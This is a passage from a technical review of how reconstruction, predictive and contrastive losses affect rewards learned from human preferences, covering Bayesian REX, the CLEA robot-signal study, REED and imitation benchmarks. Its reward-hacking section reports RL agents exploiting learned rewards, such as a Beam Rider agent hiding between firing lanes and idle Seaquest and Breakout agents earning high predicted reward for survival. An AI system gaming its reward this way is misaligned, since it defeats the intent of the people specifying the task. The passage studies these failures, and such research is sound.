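Brown and colleagues describe the autoencoder as a regulariser for the other losses, because it is meant to embed all aspects of the state. A regulariser is a term that keeps a network from fitting its training task too narrowly. An encoder can do well at inverse dynamics by tracking the player's character and ignoring the rest of the screen. If trained only on forward dynamics, it could even minimise the loss by giving every state the same embedding, which is easy to predict. With only 12 games to rank, it might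 also memorise a few incidental details that tell them apart. Having to redraw the frames discourages all of these shortcuts, but it also requires the encoder to keep details that have nothing to do with the score.

The losses also differ in how they arrange information in the embedding. The four losses other than reconstruction each use a single linear layer on top of the embedding, intended to keep information in a form that a weighted sum can read. Reconstruction doesn't encourage this, because the VAE's decoder has six layers. Temporal distance shows the effect of a linear layer most clearly. To predict the number of steps from an earlier state to a later one exactly, some weighted sum of the embedding's entries has to rise by one with every step. Since the reward is also a weighted sum of those entries, it can increase simply because time has passed.

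All five losses train on the same 12 ranked recordings that later determine the reward. The experiment used no unranked recordings, so it tests whether reconstruction extracts more information from ranked ones. Brown and colleagues list pretraining on additional exploratory play as future work.

### The ablation

Brown and colleagues ran an ablation, removing some of the losses to see what they contributed. They pretrained embeddings on the ranking loss only, on the four self-supervised losses only, and on all five. From each posterior they took two rewards, the mean of all samples and the single most probable sample (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP). They trained agents on these rewards and measured the true game score, averaged over 30 games. The table gives the better of the two results for each embedding.

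| Game | Best demonstration | Ranking only | Self-supervised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,275.7 | 180.4 | 5,870.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 409.5 | 367.4 | 393.1 |
| Enduro | 84 | 479.3 | 0.0 | 487.7 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675.3 | 683.3 | 734.7 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482.0 | 396.2 | 1,118.8 |

The self-supervised embedding did badly in three games. On Beam Rider, its better agent scored 180.4, well below the average demonstration's 686, and on Enduro, a racing game, neither agent scored. In this arm, the preferences determined the 64 reward weights but did not influence the embedding. But in Breakout and Seaquest, the self-supervised embedding came close to the others, so an encoder can sometimes find adequate features without any labels.

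Adding the self-supervised losses to the ranking loss raised the score by 37% on Beam Rider, 9% on Seaquest and 2% on Enduro. It lowered the score by 4% on Breakout and 25% on Space Invaders. Brown and colleagues stress that scores rose in three of the five games, but if the extra losses made no difference, scores would rise in three or more games half the time by chance.

The main results table and the ablation table also give the same numbers for the combined method but with the mean and MAP columns swapped, so one of the tables is mislabelled. On Enduro, the main table lists 487.7 for the mean reward and 135.0 for the MAP reward, and the ablation table reverses them. A second evaluation of the same agents, in the appendix, mostly agrees with the main table, with 496.7 for the mean and 133.6 for the MAP on Enduro, but a sentence in the accompanying text swaps the two again.

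This changes the conclusion for anyone who plans to use only one of the rewards. If the main table is right, the extra losses improved the mean reward in four games and the MAP reward in one. If the ablation table is right, they improved the mean reward in two games and the MAP reward in three. Either way, the extra losses gave better results in five of the ten comparisons.

Taking the better of the two results avoids the labelling problem, but it requires knowing the true score, and it overstates how good an embedding is when its two results are far apart. On Enduro, the ranking-only agents scored 479.3 and 472.7, and the combined ones 487.7 and 135.0. Someone choosing between the rewards without knowing the score would have been safer with the ranking loss alone. The main table's labels would at least make sense here, because a single sample has arbitrary weights in the dimensions that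 the ranking doesn't constrain, whereas averaging many samples tends to cancel them.

### How much of the difference is noise

Brown and colleagues report how much the combined method's scores varied over the 30 games. The table below compares the effect of the extra losses with this variation. Its last column compares two sets of agents whose embeddings were trained on the ranking loss alone, those of Brown and Niekum in 2019 and those in the 2020 ablation, again taking the better of mean and MAP.

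| Game | Effect of adding the self-supervised losses | Standard deviation over 30 games | 2019 ranking-only score minus 2020 ranking-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | +1,594.6 | 1,905.1 | −2,433.1 |
| Breakout | −16.4 | 63.7 | +10.2 |
| Enduro | +8.4 | 89.4 | +90.4 |
| Seaquest | +59.4 | 41.9 | +292.0 |
| Space Invaders | −363.2 | 483.1 | −41.8 |

The effect is larger than the standard deviation of a single game's score only on Seaquest, but an average over 30 games is about 5.5 times as precise as a single score. If the ranking-only agents' scores varied as much as the combined agents' scores, the changes on Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders are too large to be luck in those 30 games, but the changes on Enduro and Breakout could be.

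This calculation accounts only for variation between games. Training twice on the same reward can produce agents that play quite differently, and 30 games with one agent can't measure that difference. Brown and colleagues describe training for 50 million frames and evaluating the final agent, but don't mention repeated runs. Each score in the ablation therefore appears to come from one trained agent. The T-REX scores were the best of three runs, so comparing the two methods isn't quite fair either.

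The 2019 agents give a rough idea of how much other factors matter. In all three games where the extra losses helped, the gain was smaller than the difference between the two ranking-only results. That difference is not all noise, since the two versions also differ in network size, training data and sampling settings. The combined method beats the 2019 version only on Beam Rider, and that gain has another possible explanation. A ranking-only network that randomly switched off part of its last layer during training scored 7,243.1 on Beam Rider, more than the combined method. The same technique scored only 52.6 on Breakout and zero on Seaquest.

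The combined method's disadvantage on Space Invaders is uncertain because the ranking-only results vary. Two are close together and well above the combined method's score, but the original T-REX agent, which also learned from rankings alone, scored only 1,032.5. The ablation gives good evidence that the ranking loss is needed in some games, but rather weak evidence about what the self-supervised losses add to it.

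### What the autoencoder contributed

The experiment is weaker still as evidence about reconstruction, because the four self-supervised losses were either all present or all absent, and the VAE was never removed alone. Reconstruction might have produced the whole gain on Beam Rider, or it might have reduced a larger gain from the dynamics losses. The drop on Space Invaders can't be attributed to a particular loss either. Later work such as *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) tested a dynamics loss separately. For Bayesian REX, a fourth embedding trained on every loss except reconstruction would have shown what reconstruction contributed, ideally with several agents per embedding.

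The decoded frames give a little direct evidence about what the VAE keeps. Brown and colleagues noticed that in Space Invaders the decoded frames follow the enemy ships but seem to leave out the player's. The linear theory would predict this, since rows of aliens moving together change far more pixels than one small ship. They think the embedding probably still contains the ship's position, because the encoder needs it to predict the player's actions. That is plausible, but they did not test whether the position can be read off the embedding. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) ran tests of this kind on other encoders, and VAEs generally did worse than contrastive methods.

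The missing ship is unlikely to explain the drop in score. For T-REX, Brown and colleagues covered small patches of the screen and measured how much the predicted reward changed. In the Space Invaders frames with the highest reward, the ship's position also had little effect on the prediction, even though that network had no reconstruction loss. A reward for this game may not need to depend on the ship's position, as long as it reflects how many aliens are left.

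### Reward hacking with and without the extra losses

Beam Rider offers one anecdote in favour of the extra losses. An earlier version of Bayesian REX, trained without all of them, produced an agent that rapidly pressed left and right. This kept its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it survived for a very long time and scored almost nothing. Brown and colleagues don't say which losses were missing, so the VAE may or may not have been among them. They later used the full method's posterior to evaluate the first 2,000 steps of three agents:

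| Agent | Average predicted return | Fifth percentile of predicted return | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135.2 |
| Trained on the Bayesian REX reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649.4 |
| Presses left and right | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

The full method correctly predicted the lowest return for the agent with the trick, but the margin was small. The prediction was 78% of the return it predicted for the agent trained on the true score, even though the agent with the trick scored only about a thousandth as many points. The method also predicted a much higher return for its own agent than for one that scored three times as many points.

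In several games, the learned reward functions still rewarded staying alive more than playing well. In Breakout, an agent that never releases the ball scores nothing but can stay alive indefinitely. The 2019 version, which trained its embedding only on ranking, predicted about three times as much reward per step for this idle agent as for a partly trained agent that scored 43.8 points. The 2020 version predicted less than half as much per step for the idle agent as for an agent similar to the partly trained one. The new embedding may have helped, but other parts of the method had also changed.

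In Seaquest, a submarine game, the extra losses didn't prevent the problem. The full method assigned about 0.025 reward per step both to a partly trained agent that scored 887.6 and to an agent that did nothing and scored zero. The idle agent lasted 99,994 steps, so its average predicted return was 2,471.6, compared with 55.8 for the better player. Even the fifth percentile of its predicted return was 842.5, so the problem was not visible at the pessimistic end of the posterior. Brown and colleagues then added one recording of the idle agent to the demonstrations, ranked it, and reran the sampling with the same encoder. The idle agent's predicted return fell to −321.7, below that of every agent that played.

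## Reconstruction trained together with users' choices: the robot-signal study

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić's 2025 study of robot signals tests reconstruction more cleanly than Bayesian REX does. They trained encoders on people's choices alone, then with a reconstruction loss, then with a KL term as well, and tested every version on rankings from new people. Reconstruction helped or hurt depending on the kind of behaviour, the length of the embedding and the type of reward layer.

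### Learning from what people try and what they skip

The study's robot, Kuri, fetches items, and the researchers had fitted it with a screen and a backpack. It needs signals to tell people that it is idle, that it is searching, that it has the item in its backpack, or that it has found something too big to carry. Twenty-five people designed all four signals, choosing an image or clip for the screen, a sound and a head movement for each.

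The design program showed a summary of each option: a single frame for a clip, a picture of the frequencies for a sound, and a graph of joint angles for a movement. People could then play the promising ones on the robot. Dennler and colleagues call playing an option an exploratory action, and count options that someone saw but did not play as ignored. Nobody had to answer extra questions. USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, reports that people enjoyed the search and compared it to the video game *The Sims*.

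Contrastive learning from exploratory actions (CLEA) turns this record into triplets and trains on them with the same loss as SIRL. Half the time, the training program draws two explored options and one ignored option from a user's session, with the ignored one as the odd one out. Otherwise, it draws two ignored options and one explored option. If a user sees six sounds and plays two, there are 4 possible triplets of the first kind and 12 of the second, so a short session yields plenty of training data.

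These triplets are cruder than SIRL's, which come from people comparing three behaviours for similarity. A user who skips two sounds may have skipped one for being harsh and the other for being dull, but CLEA still pulls the two together. It relies on different users skipping sounds for different reasons, so that these accidental pairings partly cancel out.

### The seven feature spaces

| Feature space | What the encoder learns from |
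|---|---|
| Random | Nothing (it keeps its random starting weights) |
| Pretrained | Large outside datasets of video or audio |
| AE | Reconstruction |
| VAE | Reconstruction and the KL term |
| CLEA | Exploratory actions |
| CLEA+AE | Exploratory actions and reconstruction |
| CLEA+VAE | Exploratory actions, reconstruction and the KL term |

AE stands for autoencoder, which is a VAE without the KL term. Comparing CLEA with CLEA+AE therefore shows the effect of reconstruction, and comparing CLEA+AE with CLEA+VAE shows the effect of the KL term. The combined methods train on all their losses at once.

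The researchers trained separate encoders for video, sound and movement. The video and sound encoders were convolutional networks, and the movement encoder was a recurrent network, which reads the joint positions step by step. To get the Pretrained features, they used the video model X-CLIP for both the screen and the movements, and the audio model AST for the sounds.

They used separate query answers from the design sessions to choose the margin of the triplet loss and the KL weight. The chosen margin was 0.1 for video and sound and 2 for movement. The chosen KL weight was 1 for video and 10 for sound and movement. Ten was the highest KL weight they tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

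Forty-two new participants then each ranked behaviours for one signal in one modality (video, sound or movement). If they were spread evenly, each modality had about 14 people. Each person completed ten rankings of five behaviours, and each ranking gives 10 pairs, for a total of 100 pairs per person. To choose each behaviour, the researchers picked a signal from the first study and a feature space at random, then took the behaviour closest to that signal in that space. In two of the ten rankings, they reused the winners of earlier ones, and they counted the winner of the last ranking as the person's favourite.

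### Accuracy with a neural reward

For the first test, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a reward network with two layers of 256 units on 70% of a participant's data. The table below shows its accuracy on the other 30%. The last column is for a network that learned the whole reward, encoder included, from one person's answers.

| Behaviour | CLEA | CLEA+AE | CLEA+VAE | Whole network from one person's answers |
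|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 95.5% | 97.4% | 81.0% | 93.8% |
| Sound | 88.7% | 94.9% | 80.0% | 90.2% |
| Movement | 97.6% | 97.9% | 93.6% | 56.9% |

Dennler and colleagues report that CLEA+AE was the most accurate method for video and sound, and that CLEA+AE, CLEA and Random tied for first place on movement. Their appendix includes a stricter test that corrects for the number of comparisons. Under that test, CLEA and CLEA+AE both beat the other five methods for video, but neither is clearly better than the other. For movement, no difference between any two methods is significant. Sound is the only one of the three with solid evidence that reconstruction improved on CLEA.

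In this table, the KL term affects accuracy more than reconstruction does. Reconstruction raised accuracy by 0.3 to 6.2 percentage points, and the KL term then lowered it by 4.3 to 16.4 points. One would expect a high KL weight to reduce accuracy, since a neural reward layer can use any detail that the encoder keeps.

The way the test data were chosen may explain Random's strong result on movement. If the researchers split the data by pairs rather than by whole rankings, most of the test pairs follow from the training pairs. For example, someone who ranked A above B and B above C must have ranked A above C. A reward network could then score well by memorising each behaviour's place in its ranking. This only requires an embedding that keeps the behaviours distinguishable, which random weights can provide.

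Freezing the encoder also affected accuracy. On movement, a frozen random encoder did about as well as the best methods, but training the encoder too lowered accuracy to 56.9%, barely better than guessing. Dennler and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on one person's small dataset. In SIRL's simulations, by contrast, unfreezing the encoder usually helped.

### The same embeddings with a linear reward

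The second test used a linear reward and embeddings of five lengths. It measured alignment, the cosine between estimated and "true" weights, averaged over 100 pairwise comparisons. The best score in each row is in bold.

| Behaviour | Entries | AE | VAE | CLEA | CLEA+AE | CLEA+VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 8 | 0.024 | 0.269 | 0.012 | **0.315** | 0.196 |
| Video | 16 | 0.014 | **0.335** | 0.261 | 0.219 | 0.295 |
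| Video | 32 | 0.011 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.330 | **0.376** |
| Video | 64 | 0.014 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.163 | **0.293** |
| Video | 128 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.044 | **0.275** | 0.147 |
| Sound | 8 | 0.038 | 0.234 | 0.058 | 0.260 | **0.438** |
| Sound | 16 | 0.065 | 0.174 | 0.002 | 0.023 | **0.343** |
| Sound | 32 | 0.042 | 0.117 | 0.142 | 0.141 | **0.236** |
| Sound | 64 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0.113 | 0.015 | **0.198** |
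| Sound | 128 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.140 | **0.175** |
| Movement | 8 | 0.014 | 0.207 | **0.284** | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Movement | 16 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.224 | 0.208 | **0.260** |
| Movement | 32 | **0.330** | 0.192 | 0.255 | 0.192 | 0.165 |
| Movement | 64 | 0.321 | 0.203 | 0.345 | 0.207 | **0.373** |
| Movement | 128 | 0.154 | 0.346 | 0.217 | 0.147 | **0.377** |

CLEA+VAE had the lowest accuracy of the three CLEA versions for every kind of behaviour, yet here it has the best score in 10 of the 15 settings. The VAE alone is best in one setting, and the AE alone is best in another. Random and Pretrained never have the best score. Random scores close to zero on video but reaches 0.272 on movement at 128 entries, and Pretrained stays below 0.06 except at 8 entries on video and sound.

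The differences within the table are large. For sound at 16 entries, CLEA scores almost zero and CLEA+VAE scores 0.343. For movement, CLEA scores higher at 8 entries (0.284 versus 0.009), but CLEA+VAE scores higher at 128 (0.377 versus 0.217). A researcher who had tested only movement at 8 entries would have concluded that a VAE ruins a good embedding.

### How well the reversals hold up

In an appendix, Dennler and colleagues asked whether people's later exploratory actions reveal more about their preferences than their early ones. They retrained the three CLEA versions with more weight on later actions, then used simulated comparisons to score the new encoders alongside the originals. The weighting made no consistent difference, since the originals won 22 of 45 contests.

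| Setting | Method | Main table | Second evaluation, original training | Second evaluation, reweighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 16 entries | CLEA | 0.002 | −0.078 | 0.177 |
| Sound, 16 entries | CLEA+VAE | 0.343 | 0.347 | 0.273 |
| Movement, 8 entries | CLEA | 0.284 | 0.289 | 0.265 |
| Movement, 8 entries | CLEA+VAE | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.117 |
| Movement, 128 entries | CLEA | 0.217 | 0.405 | 0.335 |
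| Movement, 128 entries | CLEA+VAE | 0.377 | 0.423 | 0.276 |

The first two contrasts shrink with the reweighted training but keep their direction. In the third, CLEA+VAE's lead on movement at 128 entries falls from 0.160 to 0.018 and then becomes a deficit of 0.059.

Reweighting changed a score by 0.08 on average and by as much as 0.26, though it made no consistent difference to which version was better. Differences of less than about 0.1 in the main table are therefore not very reliable. The stars for statistical significance don't help much in judging them. Dennler and colleagues point out that every difference in the second evaluation is significant because they can rerun the simulation as often as they like, but rerunning it doesn't account for variation between trained encoders.

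Across all three evaluations, adding both reconstruction and the KL term to CLEA raised the alignment score in all 30 comparisons on video and sound, and adding reconstruction alone raised it in 26. On movement, adding both raised the score in 4 of 15 comparisons, and adding reconstruction alone raised it in 2. So for a linear reward, whether these additions help depends more consistently on the kind of behaviour than on the length of the embedding.

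### Fear and excitement

Dennler and colleagues reach the same conclusion and offer an explanation. Gestures portraying fear and excitement can have nearly the same joint positions, though people interpret them very differently. CLEA is designed to separate the two gestures. Decoding one as the other produces only a small error, so the reconstruction loss does little to keep them apart, and according to Dennler and colleagues it draws them together.

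The movement result at 128 entries is only weak evidence against the gesture explanation. CLEA+VAE, which includes reconstruction, does best there, which appears to contradict the explanation, but its lead nearly vanishes in the second evaluation. Extra room in a long embedding for both joint positions and social meaning would not account for the result, because CLEA+AE should have benefited from that room too, and it scored 0.147 at 128 entries, below plain CLEA. The improvement in CLEA+VAE came with the KL term. The VAE had already reached 0.346 without any exploratory actions, and CLEA added only 0.031 to it.

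This explanation fits the results for 8-entry embeddings less well. CLEA+VAE fails in all three evaluations, as the explanation predicts for a short embedding, but the VAE alone scores 0.207. If the VAE's embedding merged gestures that people tell apart, it should have failed too. The conflict between the two losses seems to do more damage than reconstruction alone. Reconstruction also cannot have merged the gestures completely, because a neural reward on CLEA+AE still predicted 97.9% of the choices about movement.

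Other measurements in the study fit the explanation unevenly:

- For images, the researchers looked up the nearest neighbour of a signal in each embedding. Given a map that someone had chosen for "searching", the AE and VAE returned pictures with a similar square layout, while the CLEA versions returned other maps. For a light bulb, the AE found a similar bulb, and the CLEA versions found books or a location pin. This is a good illustration of what reconstruction keeps, but it comes from video, where adding reconstruction to CLEA usually helped.
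- The test of explainability measured how close a participant's favourite lay to the nearest signal from the first study, on the theory that a familiar example can explain an unfamiliar one. On movement, CLEA+VAE scored highest, with a cosine similarity of 0.307 against 0.203 for CLEA. On video the order was reversed, with 0.136 against 0.239. This is the opposite of the pattern for alignment. (An embedding that squeezes all behaviours into one region would also get a high similarity, so the measure is not easy to interpret.)
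- A version of the appendix on the project's website counts which feature space had supplied each participant's favourite. Plain CLEA supplied 16 of them, significantly more than chance, and no other method differed significantly from chance.

### Scale and centring as another explanation

The KL term may raise the alignment score simply by pulling the average embedding towards zero, which has nothing to do with gestures. The triplet loss depends only on distances, so it does not constrain the average. The average matters because the study takes the embedding of a person's favourite behaviour as the true weights. Suppose two behaviours have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the person prefers the first. Only the difference, (0, 2), affects the answer, so the estimated weights point along (0, 1). The cosine between these and the "true" weights, (10, 1), is about 0.10. Subtracting the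 average embedding, (10, 0), from both behaviours raises the cosine to 1 without changing the information in the embedding.

Scale matters too. The method limits the reward weights to a length of at most 1, so two behaviours whose embeddings lie close together get similar scores whatever the weights are:

| Typical distance between two behaviours | Where it comes from | Highest probability the model can give to a choice |
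|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | Triplet margin of 0.1 (video and sound) | 58% |
| 1.41 | Triplet margin of 2 (movement) | 80% |
| 4 | Eight entries with a variance of 1, as the KL term encourages | 98% |

At 58%, the model treats each answer as nearly a coin toss, so a hundred answers barely narrow down the weights. Plain CLEA would therefore be at a disadvantage on video and sound, the two signals where the KL term helped, and much less so on movement. A neural reward layer can shift and rescale its input itself, so the KL term's regularization doesn't help it and only removes detail. That would explain why CLEA+VAE did best with a linear reward and worst of the three with a neural one.

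This is an inference from the published settings. It assumes that the researchers neither centred nor rescaled the embeddings before fitting the weights, and training can also push behaviours farther apart than the margin requires. It also doesn't directly explain why reconstruction without the KL term helped on video. An easy check would be to centre every embedding, scale it to the same spread, and recompute the alignment. If the difference between movement and the other two disappeared, the gesture explanation would be mostly unnecessary.

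### Later work on searching an embedding

The form of the embedding matters even more in the group's next method. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a linear reward and takes the encoder as given, listing VAEs and contrastive learning among the options. Its algorithm, CMA-ES-IG, searches the embedding for behaviours a person will like. It draws many points from a normal distribution, clusters them, and asks the person to rank the behaviours at the cluster centres. It then shifts the distribution towards the behaviours that ranked highest.

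The search uses clusters because people rank carelessly when the options look alike. An older version without them often offered near-duplicates. In tests with a robot arm that hands over objects and a small robot called Blossom that makes expressive gestures, people preferred the new version to the alternatives.

The method depends on distances in the embedding matching the differences people perceive. If the encoder put a fearful gesture next to an excited one, both would tend to fall in the same cluster, and the person would then see at most one of them in any ranking. Collecting more answers might not correct this, because the person would seldom compare the two.

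## Reconstruction compared with prediction and contrast

Unlike a VAE, other unsupervised losses train an encoder to predict what happens next or to tell one moment from another, without needing a decoder that rebuilds the input. If these losses also harm learned rewards, the problem is unsupervised training in general rather than reconstruction. The evidence is inconclusive. Predictive losses have reduced the number of preference labels needed in simulated robot tasks, but the main comparisons there were with image augmentation, not with a VAE. Two studies did compare a VAE with the other losses, but they trained policies rather than preference rewards. In one of them, the VAE did about as well as the other losses.

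### How the other losses work

Next-embedding prediction trains the encoder $\phi$ together with a small predictor $g$. From the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, the predictor guesses the embedding of the next state:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\cos\big(g(\phi(s_t), a_t),\ \phi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so the lowest possible loss is −1. As with the forward-dynamics loss in Bayesian REX, an encoder can reach this minimum by giving every state the same embedding (representation collapse). Implementations usually treat the target $\phi(s_{t+1})$ as fixed during each update, which makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

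A contrastive loss removes the trivial solution. The predictor has to pick the true next state out of $N$ candidates. If $c_i$ is the cosine between its guess and candidate $i$, and $c_+$ is the cosine for the true next state, the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{c_+/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{c_i/\tau}}$$

Under the contrastive loss, a constant encoder gives all candidates the same score, so its loss is $\log N$ (about 4.6 for 100 candidates), no better than guessing. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in cosine similarity affect the loss.

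Neither loss measures errors in the units of the input, so in the example of the robot arm and the cup, the sixty arm coordinates would not crowd out the three tilt coordinates just because their total variance is larger. But if the arm's position is enough to pick out the right next state, also encoding the tilt does little to reduce the loss. For the encoder to learn the tilt, training would need to include candidates with the same arm position and different tilts.

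A third approach models long-run dynamics through the successor measure, which describes how often an agent will visit each state in the future:

$$M^{\pi}(s, a, s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s')\Big] \approx F(s, a)^{\top} B(s')$$

$M^{\pi}(s, a, s')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s'$ when the agent starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and then follows the policy $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a visit ten steps ahead counts for 0.35. $F$ embeds the starting point (in practice it also depends on the task), and $B$ embeds the state visited. The expected return under any reward $r$ is the sum of $M^{\pi}(s, a, s')\, r(s')$ over all states $s'$, so embeddings that predict visits well can be used to estimate returns under many different rewards.

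This loss should treat brief events differently from reconstruction, which gives them little weight. A one-frame spill helps predict later states if the cup stays empty afterwards. But a near miss with the laptop doesn't change later states, so a short embedding might drop it even if people care about it a lot.

### An autoencoder without a control condition

Early work on human feedback used reconstruction without testing whether it helped. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) taught an agent in Minecraft from a person's live approval and disapproval. Their method, Deep COACH, begins with a convolutional autoencoder, which they trained on 10,000 images that an agent collected by acting at random in a small room. The encoder compresses each image from 21,168 numbers to 100. They then froze the encoder and trained two layers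 on top of it, with at most 30 hidden units.

Two of the researchers acted as trainers and taught the agent to walk to a gold block, or to patrol the edge of the room, in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 feedback signals. Arumugam and colleagues froze the encoder so that several tasks could share one set of image features and human feedback could not overwrite those features.

The experiment did not isolate the benefit of the autoencoder, because all three methods used the same pretrained encoder. Deep COACH learns a policy directly, without a reward model. Deep TAMER learns to predict the person's feedback, which makes it a kind of reward model on top of frozen reconstruction features. It learned to reach the block about as reliably as Deep COACH but patrolled less well. The third method, a linear policy on the same 100 features, failed to generalise.

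These results suggest that the embedding contained what the tasks required, at least in a form that a small neural network could use. The linear agent also lacked several of Deep COACH's other improvements, so its failure isn't clear evidence about the features. A frozen random encoder would have been the natural control. The tasks probably also favoured reconstruction, since success and almost everything that changes in the images depend on the agent's position and orientation.

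### Next-state prediction with few preference labels

REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), the method in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, applies prediction to a preference reward. It builds on PEBBLE, an earlier method that trains a policy and a reward model in turns, and it adds a step to each round:

1. The policy acts in the environment and stores every transition (a state, an action and the next state).
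2. The encoder trains on predicting the next embedding for all stored transitions.
3. The reward model takes over the encoder's new weights.
4. A simulated teacher compares pairs of clips on which three copies of the reward model disagree.
5. The reward model trains on the answers, and the policy continues with the updated reward.

This arrangement lies between pretraining and an auxiliary loss. No update uses both losses, but each round trains the encoder on the predictive loss again, so preference training can't move the encoder far from what it learned through prediction for long. The reward is a single linear layer on the state-action embedding, followed by a function that limits the output's range.

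REED has two versions, one with the plain next-embedding loss and one with the contrastive loss. The table shows the true return of the resulting policies as a percentage of the return of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over training and over ten runs. The first three tasks involve locomotion, and the last two involve moving objects with a robot arm.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE alone | With next-embedding loss | With contrastive loss |
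|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 50 | 21% | 66% | 62% |
| Walker, walk | 500 | 74% | 86% | 90% |
| Quadruped, walk | 50 | 38% | 65% | 31% |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 56% | 110% | 110% |
| Cheetah, run | 50 | 35% | 63% | 70% |
| Cheetah, run | 500 | 86% | 88% | 94% |
| Button press | 2,500 | 37% | Collapsed | 49% |
| Button press | 10,000 | 66% | Collapsed | 65% |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 15% | Collapsed | 21% |
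| Sweep into | 10,000 | 28% | Collapsed | 47% |

The table only partly supports the headline claim that 50 labels with REED are as good as 500 without it. With 50 labels, the better version of REED beats PEBBLE's result with 500 on the quadruped, comes fairly close on the walker and falls well short on the cheetah. The abstract also reports 83% for REED on the quadruped with 50 labels, but the table lists that figure for a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net. Even so, REED's gains with 50 labels on the walker and the cheetah are large, and they are the best evidence that an unsupervised loss can help a reward learned from preferences.

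Two controls make it more likely that the gain comes from prediction. REED needs a slightly different reward network, but that network did no better than the original when trained on preferences alone. An auxiliary task based on image augmentation, which alters images at random, had almost no effect on the walker with 50 labels (5.6% against 5.5%). With 1,000 labels, it multiplied the score by 4.2. REED outperformed the augmentation task at every number of labels.

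The REED experiments included no similar control with a VAE. Some of REED's advantage may come simply from training the encoder on every transition the policy has experienced, and a VAE could use the same data on the same schedule. The result with image augmentation shows that not every auxiliary task helps when labels are scarce, but it doesn't show that reconstruction would have failed.

Prediction also failed outright in the two robot-arm tasks, where the next-embedding loss produced a constant embedding that ignored the robot's actions. This solution was easy to find because objects in these tasks move slowly and the average cosine similarity between any two recorded states was already 0.9. The contrastive version avoided it. At its temperature of 0.005, a candidate with a cosine similarity of 0.99 counts as $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as one with 0.98, so the loss strongly rewards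 the encoder for keeping small differences.

The contrastive version still overfitted to its task in "sweep into". Results improved when the predictive step ran only once for every five reward updates. When there is little change, a loss that depends on it gives the encoder little training signal.

### The VAE beside other losses in imitation

*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022) directly compared reconstruction with prediction and contrast on ten image-based tasks in which an agent learns from recorded demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, a policy learns to predict the demonstrator's next action. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) also trains a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's. The policy receives more reward when the discriminator classifies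 the policy's behaviour as the demonstrator's, so the discriminator acts as a learned reward.

The researchers compared five unsupervised losses with a baseline that used only image augmentation. Four of the tasks have separate scores for training levels and new levels, which makes 14 scores in all. The table shows how many average scores were above the baseline and how many were below. The rest were equal to it.

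| Unsupervised loss | Cloning after pretraining | Cloning with the loss added | GAIL after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 6 above, 6 below | 7 above, 6 below | 3 above, 9 below |
| Decoding the next frame from this frame and the action | 2 above, 10 below | 5 above, 9 below | 2 above, 10 below |
| Predicting the action between two frames | 6 above, 7 below | 4 above, 9 below | 4 above, 10 below |
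| Contrasting altered copies of a frame (SimCLR) | 5 above, 9 below | 3 above, 11 below | 2 above, 12 below |
| Contrasting a frame's successor with other frames (Temporal CPC) | 6 above, 7 below | 3 above, 11 below | 5 above, 9 below |

The VAE did at least as well as the alternatives in cloning and ranked in the middle in GAIL. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and scores on training levels and new levels come from the same agents, so the counts give only a rough picture. They are still some evidence against reconstruction being unusually bad. None of the five losses reliably improved on augmentation.

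Augmentation itself often made a much larger difference. Removing it cut the cloning score from 874 to 452 on a simple reaching task and from 13.7 to 2.2 in new levels of the game Fruitbot. In GAIL, the score for spinning an object with a robot finger fell from 868 to zero when the discriminator trained without augmentation. Augmentation can also do harm when it alters details that matter. In cloning, the finger-spinning score was 940 without augmentation and 730 with it. Chen and colleagues point out that rotating the image hides the angle of the finger, which determines the right action.

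Cheetah-run is the one task where pretraining with image-decoding losses did clearly worse than pretraining with the others. The cloning baseline scored 690. Pretraining with the VAE lowered the score to 458 and pretraining with the next-frame decoder lowered it to 482, while the three losses that don't decode images gave scores between 661 and 687. But when the VAE or next-frame loss was trained alongside cloning, the scores were 724 and 723, both above the baseline. The images and the type of loss were the same, so the harm evidently depended on training in two separate stages. The SIRL study found something similar with a robot arm, where performance did not recover from VAE pretraining even though the encoder was unfrozen.

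Contrastive losses also failed severely. In two tasks from the MAGICAL suite, where an agent moves coloured shapes around, adding Temporal CPC to cloning lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.01 in one and from 0.80 to 0.02 in the other. In the video game CoinRun, maps of a SimCLR encoder's responses suggest that it was sensitive mainly to the background. The boundary between background and terrain moves quickly, so it is more useful than obstacles or gold for telling frames apart. An encoder can therefore neglect relevant objects even when it is not trained on pixel error.

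### What these comparisons imply for rewards

GAIL is only an indirect test of reward learning. Chen and colleagues started both the discriminator and the policy from the pretrained encoder, so an effect on the score could come from either. They also note that a GAIL discriminator does not generally converge to a valid reward for the task, because it is trained to separate the current policy from the demonstrator.

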